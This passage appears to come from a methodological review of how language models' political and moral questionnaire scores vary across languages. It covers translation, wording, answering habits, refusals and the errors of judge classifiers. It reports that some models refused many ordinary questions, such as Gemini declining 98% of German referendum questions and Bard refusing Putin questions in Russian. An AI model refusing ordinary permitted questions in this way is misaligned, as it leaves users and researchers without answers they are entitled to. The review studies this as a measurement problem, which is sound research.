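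Movement was still concentrated in a few statements. Five statements accounted for 57% of the movement on the economic axis, and some of them differed in meaning between the two languages. In the April paper, one statement moved GPT-5.2's economic coordinate by 0.36 between English and Spanish. The model's total gap was smaller, at 0.32, because other statements partly offset that shift.

The second translation into the same language was needed to show whether the choice of translation matters. In the April paper, Levy Yeyati and colleagues had extended their work from Spanish to French and taken the continuing gaps as a sign that translation wasn't responsible. But the French questionnaire is also a translation and can have its own faults.

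Good results in Spanish and French may not carry over to other languages, because machine translation handles both well. Helwe and colleagues used a single machine translation for each of their 33 languages, and suspected that the Thai translation was faulty. Two translations of the same English statement can also share a flaw, since better French won't fix a statement that makes little sense in France.

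### Rewording the questions

Rewording the questionnaires had a larger effect on the economic gaps. GPT-3.5's gap of 2.13 between Spanish and English disappeared. The number of models with a robust leftward gap in Spanish rose from one with the official wording (Mistral Large) to four of the five after the rewording. The French gaps changed less, particularly on the social axis, where those for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Mistral Large kept their direction and most of their size.

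Much of the change probably came from the English version. Rewording the English moved the economic coordinates of four models to the right by 0.91 to 2.47 units. In four models, the Spanish and French gaps both moved left by 0.8 to 2.2 units, while both of Mistral Large's moved by about 0.2 or less. Every gap in the table is measured from the English score, so a rightward shift in that score would move both gaps left. English is the usual baseline for these comparisons, but its score also depends on wording.

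DeepL may have changed the meaning of some statements when it translated them into German and back. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also collected answers to the reworded statements in separate sessions, so they don't attribute the difference in answers to wording alone. The models' answers may be very sensitive to small changes in phrasing, or the reworded questionnaire may have had a different political meaning even though it seemed equivalent. Either would make a single English questionnaire an unreliable baseline.

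### Another questionnaire and assigned roles

Levy Yeyati and colleagues also gave the models the Political Coordinates Test, another online questionnaire, from IDRlabs. The scores again depended on the language, but in a different pattern. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all scored robustly further left on economics in Spanish than in English, whereas only Mistral Large had done so on the official Political Compass Test. GPT-3.5 no longer showed the move to the right that it had shown on the official test.

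IDRlabs does not publish weights comparable to those of the Political Compass Test, so the April paper sorted the IDRlabs test's 36 statements into economic and social groups and devised its own weights. As a result, the sizes of the gaps between languages can't be compared across the two tests, but their directions can, and some reversed. In the paper, for example, GPT-4o was more libertarian in Spanish on the Political Compass Test but less libertarian in Spanish on the IDRlabs test.

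The gap between languages also depends on the instructions given with the questions. In April, the researchers had the models answer without a political role and in five Argentine political roles. GPT-5.2's economic gap between Spanish and English ranged from −0.75 when it answered as a supporter of former president Mauricio Macri to 1.83 when it answered as a Peronist. Mistral Large scored 1.75 units further left in Spanish without a role, but 0.13 units further right in Spanish on average across all six conditions. A label such as "Peronist" may call up different material in Spanish than in English, so the later study uses the questionnaire without roles as its main test.

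In these results, scores differ between languages on both questionnaires. The effect of using Spanish is not constant, even for one model, so researchers can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

### Which model looks most extreme

The effect is clearest in how the models rank. Levy Yeyati and colleagues took every pair of models and checked whether the one with the higher English score also scored higher in the other language. In Spanish, four of the ten pairs swapped places on each axis. In French, four did on the economic axis and five on the social axis. Two unrelated rankings would differ on five of the ten pairs on average, so the English order predicted the others poorly.

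Some of these reversals mean little because the models were almost tied. GPT-4o and Mistral Large differed by only 0.064 units on the social axis in English. On the economic axis, the five models were an average of 0.58 units apart in English, and switching to Spanish moved a model by 0.80 on average, which can easily change their order. Still, 13 of the 17 reversals occurred with both the official and the machine translation.

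The study ranks positions, but its coordinates can also be used to rank by extremity. The distances from the origin in this table are calculated from the published coordinates and gaps.

| Model | English | Spanish, official | Spanish, DeepL | French, official | French, DeepL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.85 | 4.78 | 4.64 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 7.76 | 8.86 | 9.17 | 10.15 | 10.53 |
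| GPT-5.2 | 8.35 | 8.84 | 8.37 | 10.16 | 10.20 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 8.70 | 8.99 | 8.52 | 8.94 | 9.74 |
| Mistral Large | 7.23 | 9.29 | 9.01 | 9.63 | 10.09 |

GPT-3.5's extremity score fell from 6.85 in English to 0.92 in French, while GPT-4o's rose from 7.76 to 10.15. Qwen-2.5 was the most extreme of the five models in English and fourth in French. Its score rose slightly, but three other models rose past it. The top two in French, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, are only 0.01 apart, so their order isn't meaningful.

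In Spanish, even the choice of translation changes which model ranks as most extreme. Mistral Large ranks first with the official questionnaire, and GPT-4o ranks first with the DeepL version, where Qwen-2.5 drops from second to third. The French ranking is more stable, and Qwen-2.5 is fourth with both translations.

The answer labels may explain part of the shift away from the center in French. GPT-4o's English coordinates, −5.68 and −5.28, are within the limits of about −6.0 and −5.5 that a left-libertarian respondent can reach without choosing a strong option. Its French coordinates, −6.62 and −7.69, are beyond those limits, so it must have chosen "strongly" sometimes. The model could have taken the same side on nearly every statement in both languages and chosen "strongly" more often in French. The coordinates alone are not enough to tell whether that comes from the French labels, the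 French statements or the model. Answers to each statement would at least separate changes of side from changes of strength.

### When German is the original

In most of the multilingual studies, English is the original and every other language is a translation, so it is hard to tell whether an effect comes from the language or from the translation. In Rettenberger et al. and Exler et al., the English questions are the translations. If translated questions generally led to milder answers, models should look milder in English in both studies.

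Rettenberger and colleagues had five open models from the Llama and Mistral families answer yes, neutral or no to statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice tool. Most of the models took clearer positions in German and gave more neutral answers in English. Llama 2 7B was neutral so consistently in English that the tool could not match it with any party. Llama 3 70B never gave a neutral answer in either language, and its party matches changed little. Its match with the Greens was 88.2% in German and 86.8% in English, and its match with the far-right AfD was 21.1% in German and 17.1% in English.

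Exler and colleagues found the opposite pattern with seven models, including the same Llama 3 70B. On average, the models gave about seven more neutral answers in German than in English. Llama 3 70B gave more than 20 neutral answers in German and none in English. DeepSeek R1 and Mistral 7B gave more neutral answers in English than in German, and Mistral was neutral on all but three of the English statements.

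So a general tendency for translation to make answers milder can't explain both studies. It also doesn't fit the results of Levy Yeyati and colleagues, where four of the five models were further from the centre in both translated languages than in the original English.

The two German studies differ in too many ways to show what caused the reversal. One used European issues and the other national ones. To prevent evasive answers, Rettenberger and colleagues began the model's reply with words meaning "My opinion in one word", while Exler and colleagues asked the model to mark its answer inside a longer reply. Their English instructions also include "Never explain yourself!", which has no equivalent in the German. This might have discouraged qualified answers in English, so it could account for part of the apparent language effect.

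Native German speakers translated the statements for Exler and colleagues. They would have understood the German originals well, but the European Social Survey has people translate into their mother tongue, because they more easily notice subtle differences in their own language, such as that between "passed on" and "allowed to be passed on".

Neutral answers also affect the measure of political lean. Exler and colleagues matched each model with five German parties and averaged the parties' positions on a left–right scale, weighted by the matches. The models leaned left by an average of 13.5% in German and 15.0% in English. A neutral answer counts as half a match with any party that said yes or no, so more neutral answers make the matches more equal and pull the result towards zero. Exler and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a political preference that depends on the language,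 but the extra neutral answers alone could have produced it. The midpoint is also specific to Germany, because the scale follows the seating order in parliament, which puts the Greens at zero, between the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats.

### What would separate language from wording

A simple equation shows what these designs can and can't separate:

score = model + language + version + interaction + noise

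The first term is the model's average score. The language term is a shift that all models share in that language, and the version term is the effect of a particular questionnaire text. The interaction is the model's own shift in that language, and the noise is the variation between runs. With one questionnaire per language, the language and version terms always occur together, so more runs only reduce the noise and cannot separate the two terms.

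The questionnaire is less likely to explain cases where a change of language affects models differently, such as GPT-3.5 moving right in French while GPT-5.2 moved left, because both models received the same text. But models can also respond differently to the same flaw in the text. One may answer the literal meaning of a badly translated statement, while another answers the intended meaning.

Using several versions of the questionnaire in each language would reduce the effect of wording. Suppose economic scores vary between versions in the same language with a standard deviation of 1 unit, which is plausible given the rewording results. With one version per language, wording alone would give the gap between two languages a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 units. Averaging the scores from eight independent versions in each language would reduce this to √(2 ÷ 8), or 0.5 units.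 A gap of 1.5 units could then be fairly convincing evidence of a difference beyond wording, whereas with one version per language it would be unremarkable.

Averaging across versions can't remove a fault they all share. To remove it, researchers would need to write some of the statements in each language and translate them into the others. They would also need to drop statements about institutions that only one country has, or replace them with concrete descriptions. *Measurement Instruments in Cross National Surveys* (Behr et al., 2016) makes a similar point about surveys of people, where comparability requires careful design and translation as well as statistical checks after data collection.

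As another check, researchers could randomly give bilingual people one language version or the other and look for statements that the two groups answer differently. This would identify statements that may have changed in translation, without using a language model. However, bilingual people may not read a question the way other speakers do, and their opinions might shift a little with the language.

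Researchers should test the instructions as well as the statements. They could combine French statements with English instructions, and English statements with French instructions, to see which affects the score. For extremity, they should also test several translations of the answer labels and report separately how often a model changes sides and how often it only changes from "agree" to "strongly agree".

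## How refusals, answering habits and errors change a score

A model with the same politics in two languages can get different scores even if the test is perfectly translated. It may be worse at one language and get some answers wrong, answer "yes" more readily in one than in the other, or refuse more questions. Random mistakes pull its score towards the score that random answers would get, which often looks moderate. A fixed answering habit can make the score look extreme, and refusals can make it look more moderate or more extreme.

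### Random errors

Suppose a model gives its intended answer to most statements, but misreads a share *e* of them and picks an option at random. The expected weight on each statement is then (1 − e) times the weight of the intended answer, plus e times the average weight of all the options. A questionnaire score adds up these weights, so the same relation holds for the whole score:

observed score = (1 − e) × intended score + e × score of a random answerer

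Suppose a model's intended score is −6, but it misreads 30% of the statements and in effect answers those at random. If random answers score 0 on average, its observed score would average 0.7 × (−6) + 0.3 × 0, or −4.2. A model that made no mistakes in English but misread 30% of the Persian statements would therefore look less extreme in Persian, even if its politics were the same in both languages.

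The random answerer's score depends on the item weights and need not be 0. Debevc and colleagues found that random answers to the Political Compass Test average out at the centre of the chart. If a questionnaire gave more weight to right-wing answers, a random answerer might score +2, and the observed score in the example would then be −3.6.

A single set of random answers to the Political Compass Test rarely lands exactly at the centre. Debevc and colleagues calculate that random answers have a variance of 3.91 on the economic axis and 1.54 on the social axis, so a set of them typically lands √(3.91 + 1.54), or about 2.3 units, from the centre. A researcher who measures the distance of each run and then averages the distances will therefore find some extremity even in random answers. Averaging the coordinates before measuring the distance avoids this.

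Random errors can make a model look more moderate by distance but more extreme by its share of "strongly" answers. A random answer is one of the two "strongly" options half of the time. If a model would normally choose them for 10% of the statements, and 30% of its answers are replaced by random ones, the share rises to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%, or 22%.

Incoherent answers may pull a model's score toward the political centre. Base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, often give such answers. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado found that base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families scored close to the centre, and that their results were mostly indistinguishable from those of random answers. For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he gave a set of models three political tests, ten times each. The base models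 again scored near the centre, but three other methods showed a very mild left lean. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers may have added noise to the tests. A chatbot could have a similar problem in a language it handles poorly, though he did not test this.

Random errors should shrink both coordinates towards zero by about the same proportion, so we can check whether they could explain a published gap. In Yuksel and colleagues' results, ChatGPT-3.5's French coordinates were 54% and 42% of its English ones. Random answers to about half of the French statements would produce roughly this pattern. But in Persian, both coordinates had the opposite sign from the English ones. The Persian social score was 2.26, and even a model answering entirely at random would score that high only about 3% of the time. Random errors in French also can't explain why GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 scored further from the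 centre in French than in English in Levy Yeyati and colleagues' study.

### Fixed habits

A fixed answering habit doesn't average out in the same way. Some models tend to agree with whatever they read, and others favour a particular position in the list of options. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) found that models favoured the last option on questions from the World Values Survey.

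The effect of a habit of agreeing depends on the mix of statements. Suppose agreement counts as right-wing on some statements and left-wing on the others, which survey researchers call reversed. If the habit adds the same number of points to every rating, it pushes the score right on the first kind and left on the second. With equally weighted statements, of which a share *r* is reversed,

score = position + habit × (1 − 2r)

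The habit's effect on the score cancels out when half of the statements are reversed, but half of the effect remains when only a quarter are. A model with a habit of +2 in one language and −2 in another would then score two points further right in the first, even if its political position were the same in both.

Balancing the statements protects the position score from a habit of agreeing, but it doesn't protect every measure of extremity. A model that strongly agrees with everything would score 0 on a balanced questionnaire, even though every answer would be the strongest available. Debevc and colleagues averaged over different orders of the options, which cancels a preference for the first option but not a habit of agreeing. They point out that a model that always agrees can still end up near an edge of the chart.

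*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) measured answering habits in 56 models, using a 300-item personality questionnaire that almost 21,000 people had also completed. The questionnaire pairs ordinary items such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person should rate the first high and the second low, whereas someone who favours high numbers will rate both high.

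For each trait, the researchers averaged a model's ratings separately for the ordinary and the reversed items. Half the difference between the two averages is the trait's distance from the midpoint, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, is the response bias. Suppose a model averages 4.0 on the ordinary anxiety items and 3.6 on the reversed ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6) ÷ 2, or 3.2, and its response bias is (4.0 + 3.6) ÷ 2 − 3, or 0.8. The model looks fairly anxious on the ordinary items alone, but most of that comes from favouring high numbers.

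The two averages were negatively correlated across people (−0.69 to −0.82 for the five traits) and positively correlated across models (0.61 to 0.81). Meyer and colleagues calculate the share of the variation due to response bias as (1 + correlation) ÷ 2, which gives 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item.

The 81–90% is the share of the differences between models on a personality questionnaire that came from answering habits, not the share of a model's answers that habit determines. It doesn't directly measure how habit affects answers to political questions. The share would also be high if all the models had similar personalities, since little besides habit would then distinguish them. Proprietary models were less biased than open ones but more biased than the average person. The bias went in both directions, so a general tendency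 to agree with users can't explain it.

### Saying yes in different languages

Meyer and colleagues compared models rather than languages. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for a tendency to agree in English, German and Polish. The models classified legal texts, for example by judging whether a contract clause was valid or void. Braun asked each question in a neutral form that named both options, and in several yes/no forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

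Braun found no general tendency among the models to agree. In English, turning the neutral question into a simple yes/no question made all five models reject the first option more often. GPT-4o did so for 2,145 of 3,394 texts, up from 1,265. Braun concluded that the models are biased towards the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

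The "disagree" questions support this conclusion less well. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to them with the number of times the model chose the second option, such as "void", in the neutral version. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means the clause is valid. Combining the "agree" and "disagree" questions gives a more direct test. A model that keeps the same judgment should say yes to exactly one of the two, so half of its answers should be yes, whatever the texts are about. The table gives the actual shares, calculated from Braun's counts.

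| Model | English | German | Polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 48% | 64% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 60% | 43% | 58% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 67% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 50% | 66% |

By this test, four of the models leaned towards "yes" in English, and the size of the lean varied by language. GPT-4o showed almost no lean in English and German but did show one in Polish. The test can't fully separate habit from misreading, because a model that overlooks the "dis" in "disagree" will answer the "agree" and "disagree" questions the same way. The German and Polish results also come from one task each, compared with seven in English.

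The meaning of "yes" can also vary. When asked "Do you not agree?", a Japanese speaker who doesn't agree can answer *hai*, "yes", to confirm the negative. French and German have separate words, *si* and *doch*, for contradicting a negative. For *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models about short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They classified many of the replies in two ways, by the opening "yes" or "no" and by the meaning of the whole sentence. The two classifications conflicted in 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

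Models were biased toward answering "no" to ordinary questions in all 48 combinations of model and language. On average, they were about 22 percentage points less likely to judge an act wrong when asked whether it was wrong than when asked whether it was right. More than half of the variation in the size of this bias was specific to particular combinations of model and language, so researchers can't remove the bias with one correction per model or one per language.

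Huang and colleagues averaged over both wordings to cancel out the models' tendency to say yes. They then removed the judgments that the models shared in each language and looked for the closest match to each remaining pattern. When the models chose between written-out judgments, the closest match was the same model in another language in 39 of 48 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. When they answered in free sentences, this fell to 15. This suggests that some of a model's moral judgments carry over between languages even when its tendency to say yes does not.

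### Forty-eight Swiss votes

In a test based on real referendums, answering habits and refusals together affected models' political answers. Swiss citizens vote on national proposals several times a year and receive an official booklet about each one. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine models the booklets for 48 votes held between March 2021 and March 2026, on subjects such as taxation, immigration and energy. The government publishes the booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, so the test didn't need new translations.

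The models read the booklet's summary and had to answer yes or no. Barmettler also tried longer extracts, but the main results use the summary. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German questions, so he left it out of the comparison. The table gives the share of votes on which each of the other models answered consistently across languages, followed by its yes rate in each language.

| Model | Consistent | German | French | Italian | Romansh |
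|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

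Mistral's yes rate was 17% in German and 82% in Romansh. But it left 42% of the 48 Romansh questions unanswered, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers, of which about 23 were yes. Counting the unanswered questions as no gives a rate of about 48%, and counting them as yes gives about 90%. Even 48% is almost three times the German rate, so the refusals can't explain the whole gap.

A model can change how often it answers yes without changing political side. Yes was the progressive answer in 23 of the 40 votes and the conservative answer in 17. On a scale from −1 (always conservative) to +1 (always progressive), a model that always answered no would score −0.15, and one that always answered yes would score +0.15. If yes had been the progressive answer in nearly all the votes, switching from always no to always yes would have looked like an almost complete political reversal.

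Two models rejected most proposals, whether progressive or conservative. In German, Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Barmettler calls this an aversion to change. Rejecting most proposals can also affect which party a model appears to support, because left-wing parties more often recommended change. On a Swiss voting advice application, most of the models had agreed most with parties on the left, but on the referendums five of the eight agreed most with the centrist party Die Mitte.

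A strong habit of giving one answer also makes a model look consistent. If Grok's answers in the four languages were unrelated, its low yes rates alone would produce four matching answers on about 61% of the votes. The figure for GPT-5.4 would be about 13%, because it said yes about half the time. Grok's actual 83% is therefore much weaker evidence of stable opinions than GPT-5.4's 98%. But GPT-5.4 may have memorized the results of some votes, which would make its answers consistent even without a political opinion behind them.

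The consistency figures leave out unanswered questions, which makes models that refuse often look more consistent because they give fewer answers that could differ. Barmettler also left the title and date of each vote in German in every version, which may have made the answers more alike. He set the temperature to 0 to remove most of the randomness, but didn't reword the instructions within each language. Some models that answered differently across languages might therefore also have changed their answers if the German question had been reworded.

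### What to do with non-answers

Researchers can drop non-answers, score them at the midpoint or report them as a separate category. The choice matters little when non-answers are rare, as in Didenko and colleagues' study, which dropped 1.8% of its English answers and 2.1% of its Russian ones. But it matters a lot for a model like Llama-3.1-8B, which may have left nearly half of the Political Compass Test unanswered in Russian in Gurgurov and colleagues' study.

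Dropping non-answers works if the model would have answered the missing questions much like the rest, but that is unlikely when it refuses the most sensitive ones. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used 47 questions about values from the European Social Survey. The questions that at least one model refused completely included the two that people most often left unanswered, which were about their own place on the left–right scale and about claims of sexual harassment. Sensitive subjects can also differ by language. Barmettler cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's former chatbot Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19% in English.

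Suppose a model has the same opinions in English and Persian on ten equally weighted statements. On a scale from −10 to +10, its opinions score −3 on each of six mild statements and −9 on each of four contentious ones. The model answers all ten in English but refuses the four contentious ones in Persian.

| Treatment | English | Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the missing answers | −5.4 | −3.0 |
| Score them at the midpoint | −5.4 | −1.8 |
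| Use only statements answered in both languages | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Report the lowest and highest possible scores | −5.4 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

Using only the statements answered in all the languages compared gives a fair comparison, but only for the less contentious part of the questionnaire. Scoring non-answers at the midpoint has the same effect as random errors, with *e* as the share of non-answers, and makes a model that refuses look more moderate. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) argues that a middle option is different from an option not to answer, because people choose the middle when they partly agree, are undecided or don't want to say. It therefore records refusals separately from middle answers.

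Midpoint scoring is harder still on the Political Compass Test, which has no neutral option. Giving each missing answer a weight of 0 pulls the social score towards 2.41, not 0, because of the constant in the scoring formula. Suppose a model would score −6 on the social axis if it answered every statement, but it leaves 30% of typical statements unanswered. Zero weights would give it about −3.5, while a true midpoint would give −4.2.

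Reporting refusals separately avoids assigning a model opinions it did not express. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports refusals as a result and calculates political scores only from the remaining answers. As a check, it also scores every refusal at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the finding. The same check would work for comparisons between languages. If a model scores −6 on a scale from −10 to +10 and leaves 10% of the statements unanswered, its score across all statements must lie between −6.4 and −4.4, assuming equal weights. With 47% unanswered, the range is −7.9 to +1.5, which is too wide to show which side of the centre the model is on.

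Researchers also have to recognise refusals in every language they test. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and flagged replies of fewer than 50 characters, then checked many of the matches by hand. The English phrases would miss refusals in Chinese, and the length limit could remove genuine answers, because a complete argument in Chinese can take fewer than 50 characters.

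### Controls for habits and errors

Reversed statements are the most useful control for a model's habit of agreeing, provided each reversal is as clear in translation as in the original. Negative questions cause their own problems, so "taxes on the rich should fall" is a better reversal of "taxes on the rich should rise" than "taxes on the rich should not rise".

Swapping the order of the options tests whether a model favours the first or second option regardless of what it says. In Didenko and colleagues' questionnaire, the answer that raised the score came second in 129 of the 141 items where they could identify it. They kept the order fixed in their main run, so a model that favoured the second option would have got a higher score. Averaging over both orders removes this effect but can make a model look neutral when it isn't, because a model that always picks the first option chooses each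 answer half the time. Researchers should therefore also report how often the answer changes when they swap the options.

A model's reliance on option order could affect comparisons of extremity between languages. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested eight models on 18 moral dilemmas in the original language and in English. The share of answers favouring one side differed by an average of 0.20 between the two versions, and the choices were generally more one-sided in English. Stronger opinions in English could explain this, but so could a greater reliance on option order in the original language.

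Averaging repeated runs reduces chance variation, but errors still move the score towards the random answerer's. In the earlier example, the average of many runs would settle at −4.2, not −6. Taking the most common answer to each statement can work better. With four options and e at 0.3, the model gives its intended answer 77.5% of the time and each of the others 7.5% of the time, so the intended answer soon becomes the most common. This only helps if the mistakes vary between runs. If the model misinterprets a statement the same way each time, its most common answer will be wrong.

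Repeating a question at a temperature of 0 adds very little information. Didenko and colleagues asked most of their models about 225 questions 30 times each, but the answers were so similar that a typical model's 6,000 or more replies carried about as much information as 227 independent ones. They conclude from earlier work that researchers with a fixed budget should swap the options rather than add more repeats.

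Researchers could also estimate the error rate by adding simple factual questions in each language. A random yes/no answer is right half of the time, so a model that gets 15% of them wrong is answering about 30% at random, which makes *e* about 0.3. If a random answerer scores 0 on the political test, the model's intended score is the observed score divided by 0.7. This method will underestimate *e* if the political statements are harder to understand than the factual questions.

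The factual questions should have equal numbers of yes and no answers. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) measured accuracy separately for each kind of question and used the worse result. A model that always says yes gets 50% on average but 0% by this stricter measure. They tested 29 models on logic questions in English, and only nine did better than chance.

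## How weak classifiers and judge models distort scores in some languages

Letting a model write freely avoids the problem of translated answer options, but the classifier or judge model that scores the text may be good at English and poor at Persian. A model that is equally extreme in both languages can then get different scores.

Researchers commonly score a text in a language other than English by translating it and using an English tool, training a classifier on the original language, or giving the original text to a multilingual judge model. All three methods produce errors, and the effect on the score depends on the kind of errors as well as their number.

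### Missed texts and false alarms

A tool's sensitivity is the share of extreme texts that it flags as extreme. Its specificity is the share of all other texts that it correctly leaves unflagged. The share of extreme texts it reports is

reported share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the extreme texts that the tool catches, and the second counts its false alarms. The table applies the formula to three imaginary languages in which a model is equally extreme.

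| Language | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported if 10% are extreme | Reported if 50% are extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.97 | 11.7% | 46.5% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.97 | 7.7% | 26.5% |
| C | 0.5 | 0.85 | 18.5% | 32.5% |

The tool misses half of the extreme texts in both B and C, and in C it also flags 15% of the texts that aren't extreme. When the true share of extreme texts is 10%, B looks milder than A, but C looks more extreme because it has nine times as many non-extreme texts as extreme ones. When half of the texts are extreme, false alarms matter less and C looks milder than A. A researcher who knows only that a tool is less accurate in a language therefore can't tell whether the score is too high or too low.

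The formula is linear, like the one that linked questionnaire scores to positions. Its intercept is the false-alarm rate, and its slope is sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.87 in A and 0.35 in C. If retraining the model raised the true share of extreme texts by 10 percentage points in both languages, the reported share would rise by 8.7 points in A and 3.5 in C.

Equal F1 scores don't guarantee comparable extremity scores either. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are extreme. One classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 35 others, while a second catches 70 and wrongly flags 5. Both have an F1 score of 0.8, but the first labels 12.5% of the texts extreme and the second 7.5%. Lim and Röttger's judge model had nearly equal F1 scores in English and Chinese, which therefore supports the large gaps they found better than the small ones, such as Llama-3.3's in one-sided texts about China.

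### Evidence from hate-speech detection

Few studies measure these error rates for political extremity in several languages. The nearest evidence comes from tools that detect hate and abuse. In 2022, Multilingual HateCheck extended an English test to ten more languages. Experts who were native speakers wrote hateful statements and harmless ones that resemble them. In 2025, AfriHate added datasets in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers who knew the local culture. Models' performance on AfriHate depended heavily on the language.

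*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) evaluated five openly available tools on the English test and Multilingual HateCheck. It used hateful statements that contain no slur, profanity or explicit insult, and harmless statements that included replies quoting hate to oppose it. The table shows three of the tools in five of the 11 languages. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless statements flagged, then the percentage of hateful statements missed.

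| Language | Word list | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7 / 60.7 | 26.2 / 8.6 | 60.7 / 0.7 |
| German | 30.6 / 83.4 | 31.0 / 15.9 | 65.4 / 5.5 |
| Polish | 13.6 / 85.0 | 31.1 / 18.6 | 63.9 / 2.9 |
| Arabic | 4.3 / 100.0 | 28.7 / 63.4 | 69.0 / 15.9 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.0 / 100.0 | 19.9 / 77.1 | 56.7 / 40.0 |

The word list flagged nothing in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, while the test's Hindi is in Latin letters, as many people write it online. Someone who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the list works best in Hindi. Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to detect harmful content, raised false alarms at broadly similar rates in Arabic and English but missed about seven times as much hate in Arabic as in English.

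By the formula above, Qwen3Guard would flag about 33% of texts as hateful both in an English set where 10% are hateful and in an Arabic set where 50% are. Real texts should produce fewer false alarms, because every harmless statement in the test resembles hate. Even so, the calculation shows that two sets with the same score can have very different true shares of hate.

A larger model can still be weak in some languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well each tool ranked hateful statements above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average across nine languages rose from 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8B version. In Arabic, the score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

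The test used the guard models outside their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot. The test statements also follow templates, and none of the 11 languages has as few resources as languages like Wolof or Balochi, where tools could do worse. All three authors have ties to a company that develops a different kind of detection system, although they didn't test its products.

### Translating the text into English

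Translating everything into English lets researchers apply the same tool and threshold to every text, but the translation may change the tone. An insult can become mild criticism, and sarcasm can become a sincere statement. A slur may have no English equivalent of the same force, or its translation may be offensive when the original use was affectionate.

Coded terms are even harder. Some on the German far right use *Umvolkung*, a word with a Nazi history, for the supposed replacement of Germans by immigrants. Translating it as "population change" would remove the reason for calling a sentence that uses it extreme. In their survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) list coded speech, sarcasm and stereotypes among what automated systems often miss, and warn that translation can remove the social context a reader needs.

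Texts that mix languages are hard to translate as well as to score. City speakers of Wolof, the most widely spoken language in Senegal, borrow heavily from French, and few people follow the official spelling. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,900 papers on African languages, only 32 of which dealt with Wolof. Senegal's other national languages had even less coverage. Mixed language and irregular spelling may matter less for chatbots than for social media, since chatbots tend to write in a standard style, but they would matter if a user wrote in mixed language or asked for a post in the style of a party's supporters.

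*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to predict how members of the European Parliament had voted, based on their speeches. GPT-4o was right for 84.2% of the speeches in the original languages, and for 75.8% to 78.1% after translation by three different systems. Translation probably removed some political cues. But the original language also hints at the speaker's country, which may help predict a vote, so lost meaning may not explain the whole drop.

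Translation can also help. *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026) had models label opinions about language in Luxembourgish news comments. DeepSeek did best on the original comments, but the other models did slightly better on machine translations, and GPT-5 got the best overall result on the English translations. If a tool handles Luxembourgish poorly, a decent translation can lose less information than the tool misses in the original. To find out which loss is larger, researchers have to compare both sets of scores with labels from people who read the language.

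### Classifiers built for one language

A classifier trained on texts in the original language can learn its slurs, slogans and spelling if it has enough labelled examples. *PolERo* (2026), a study of how Romanian politicians evade questions, recommends at least 3,000 labelled examples and a language model trained on Romanian text. With these, a classifier with under 500 million parameters competed with much larger models at judging whether an answer was clear, but was less reliable at identifying the type of evasion. An extremity score may face a similar problem because it has to separate strong views from moderate ones on the same side.

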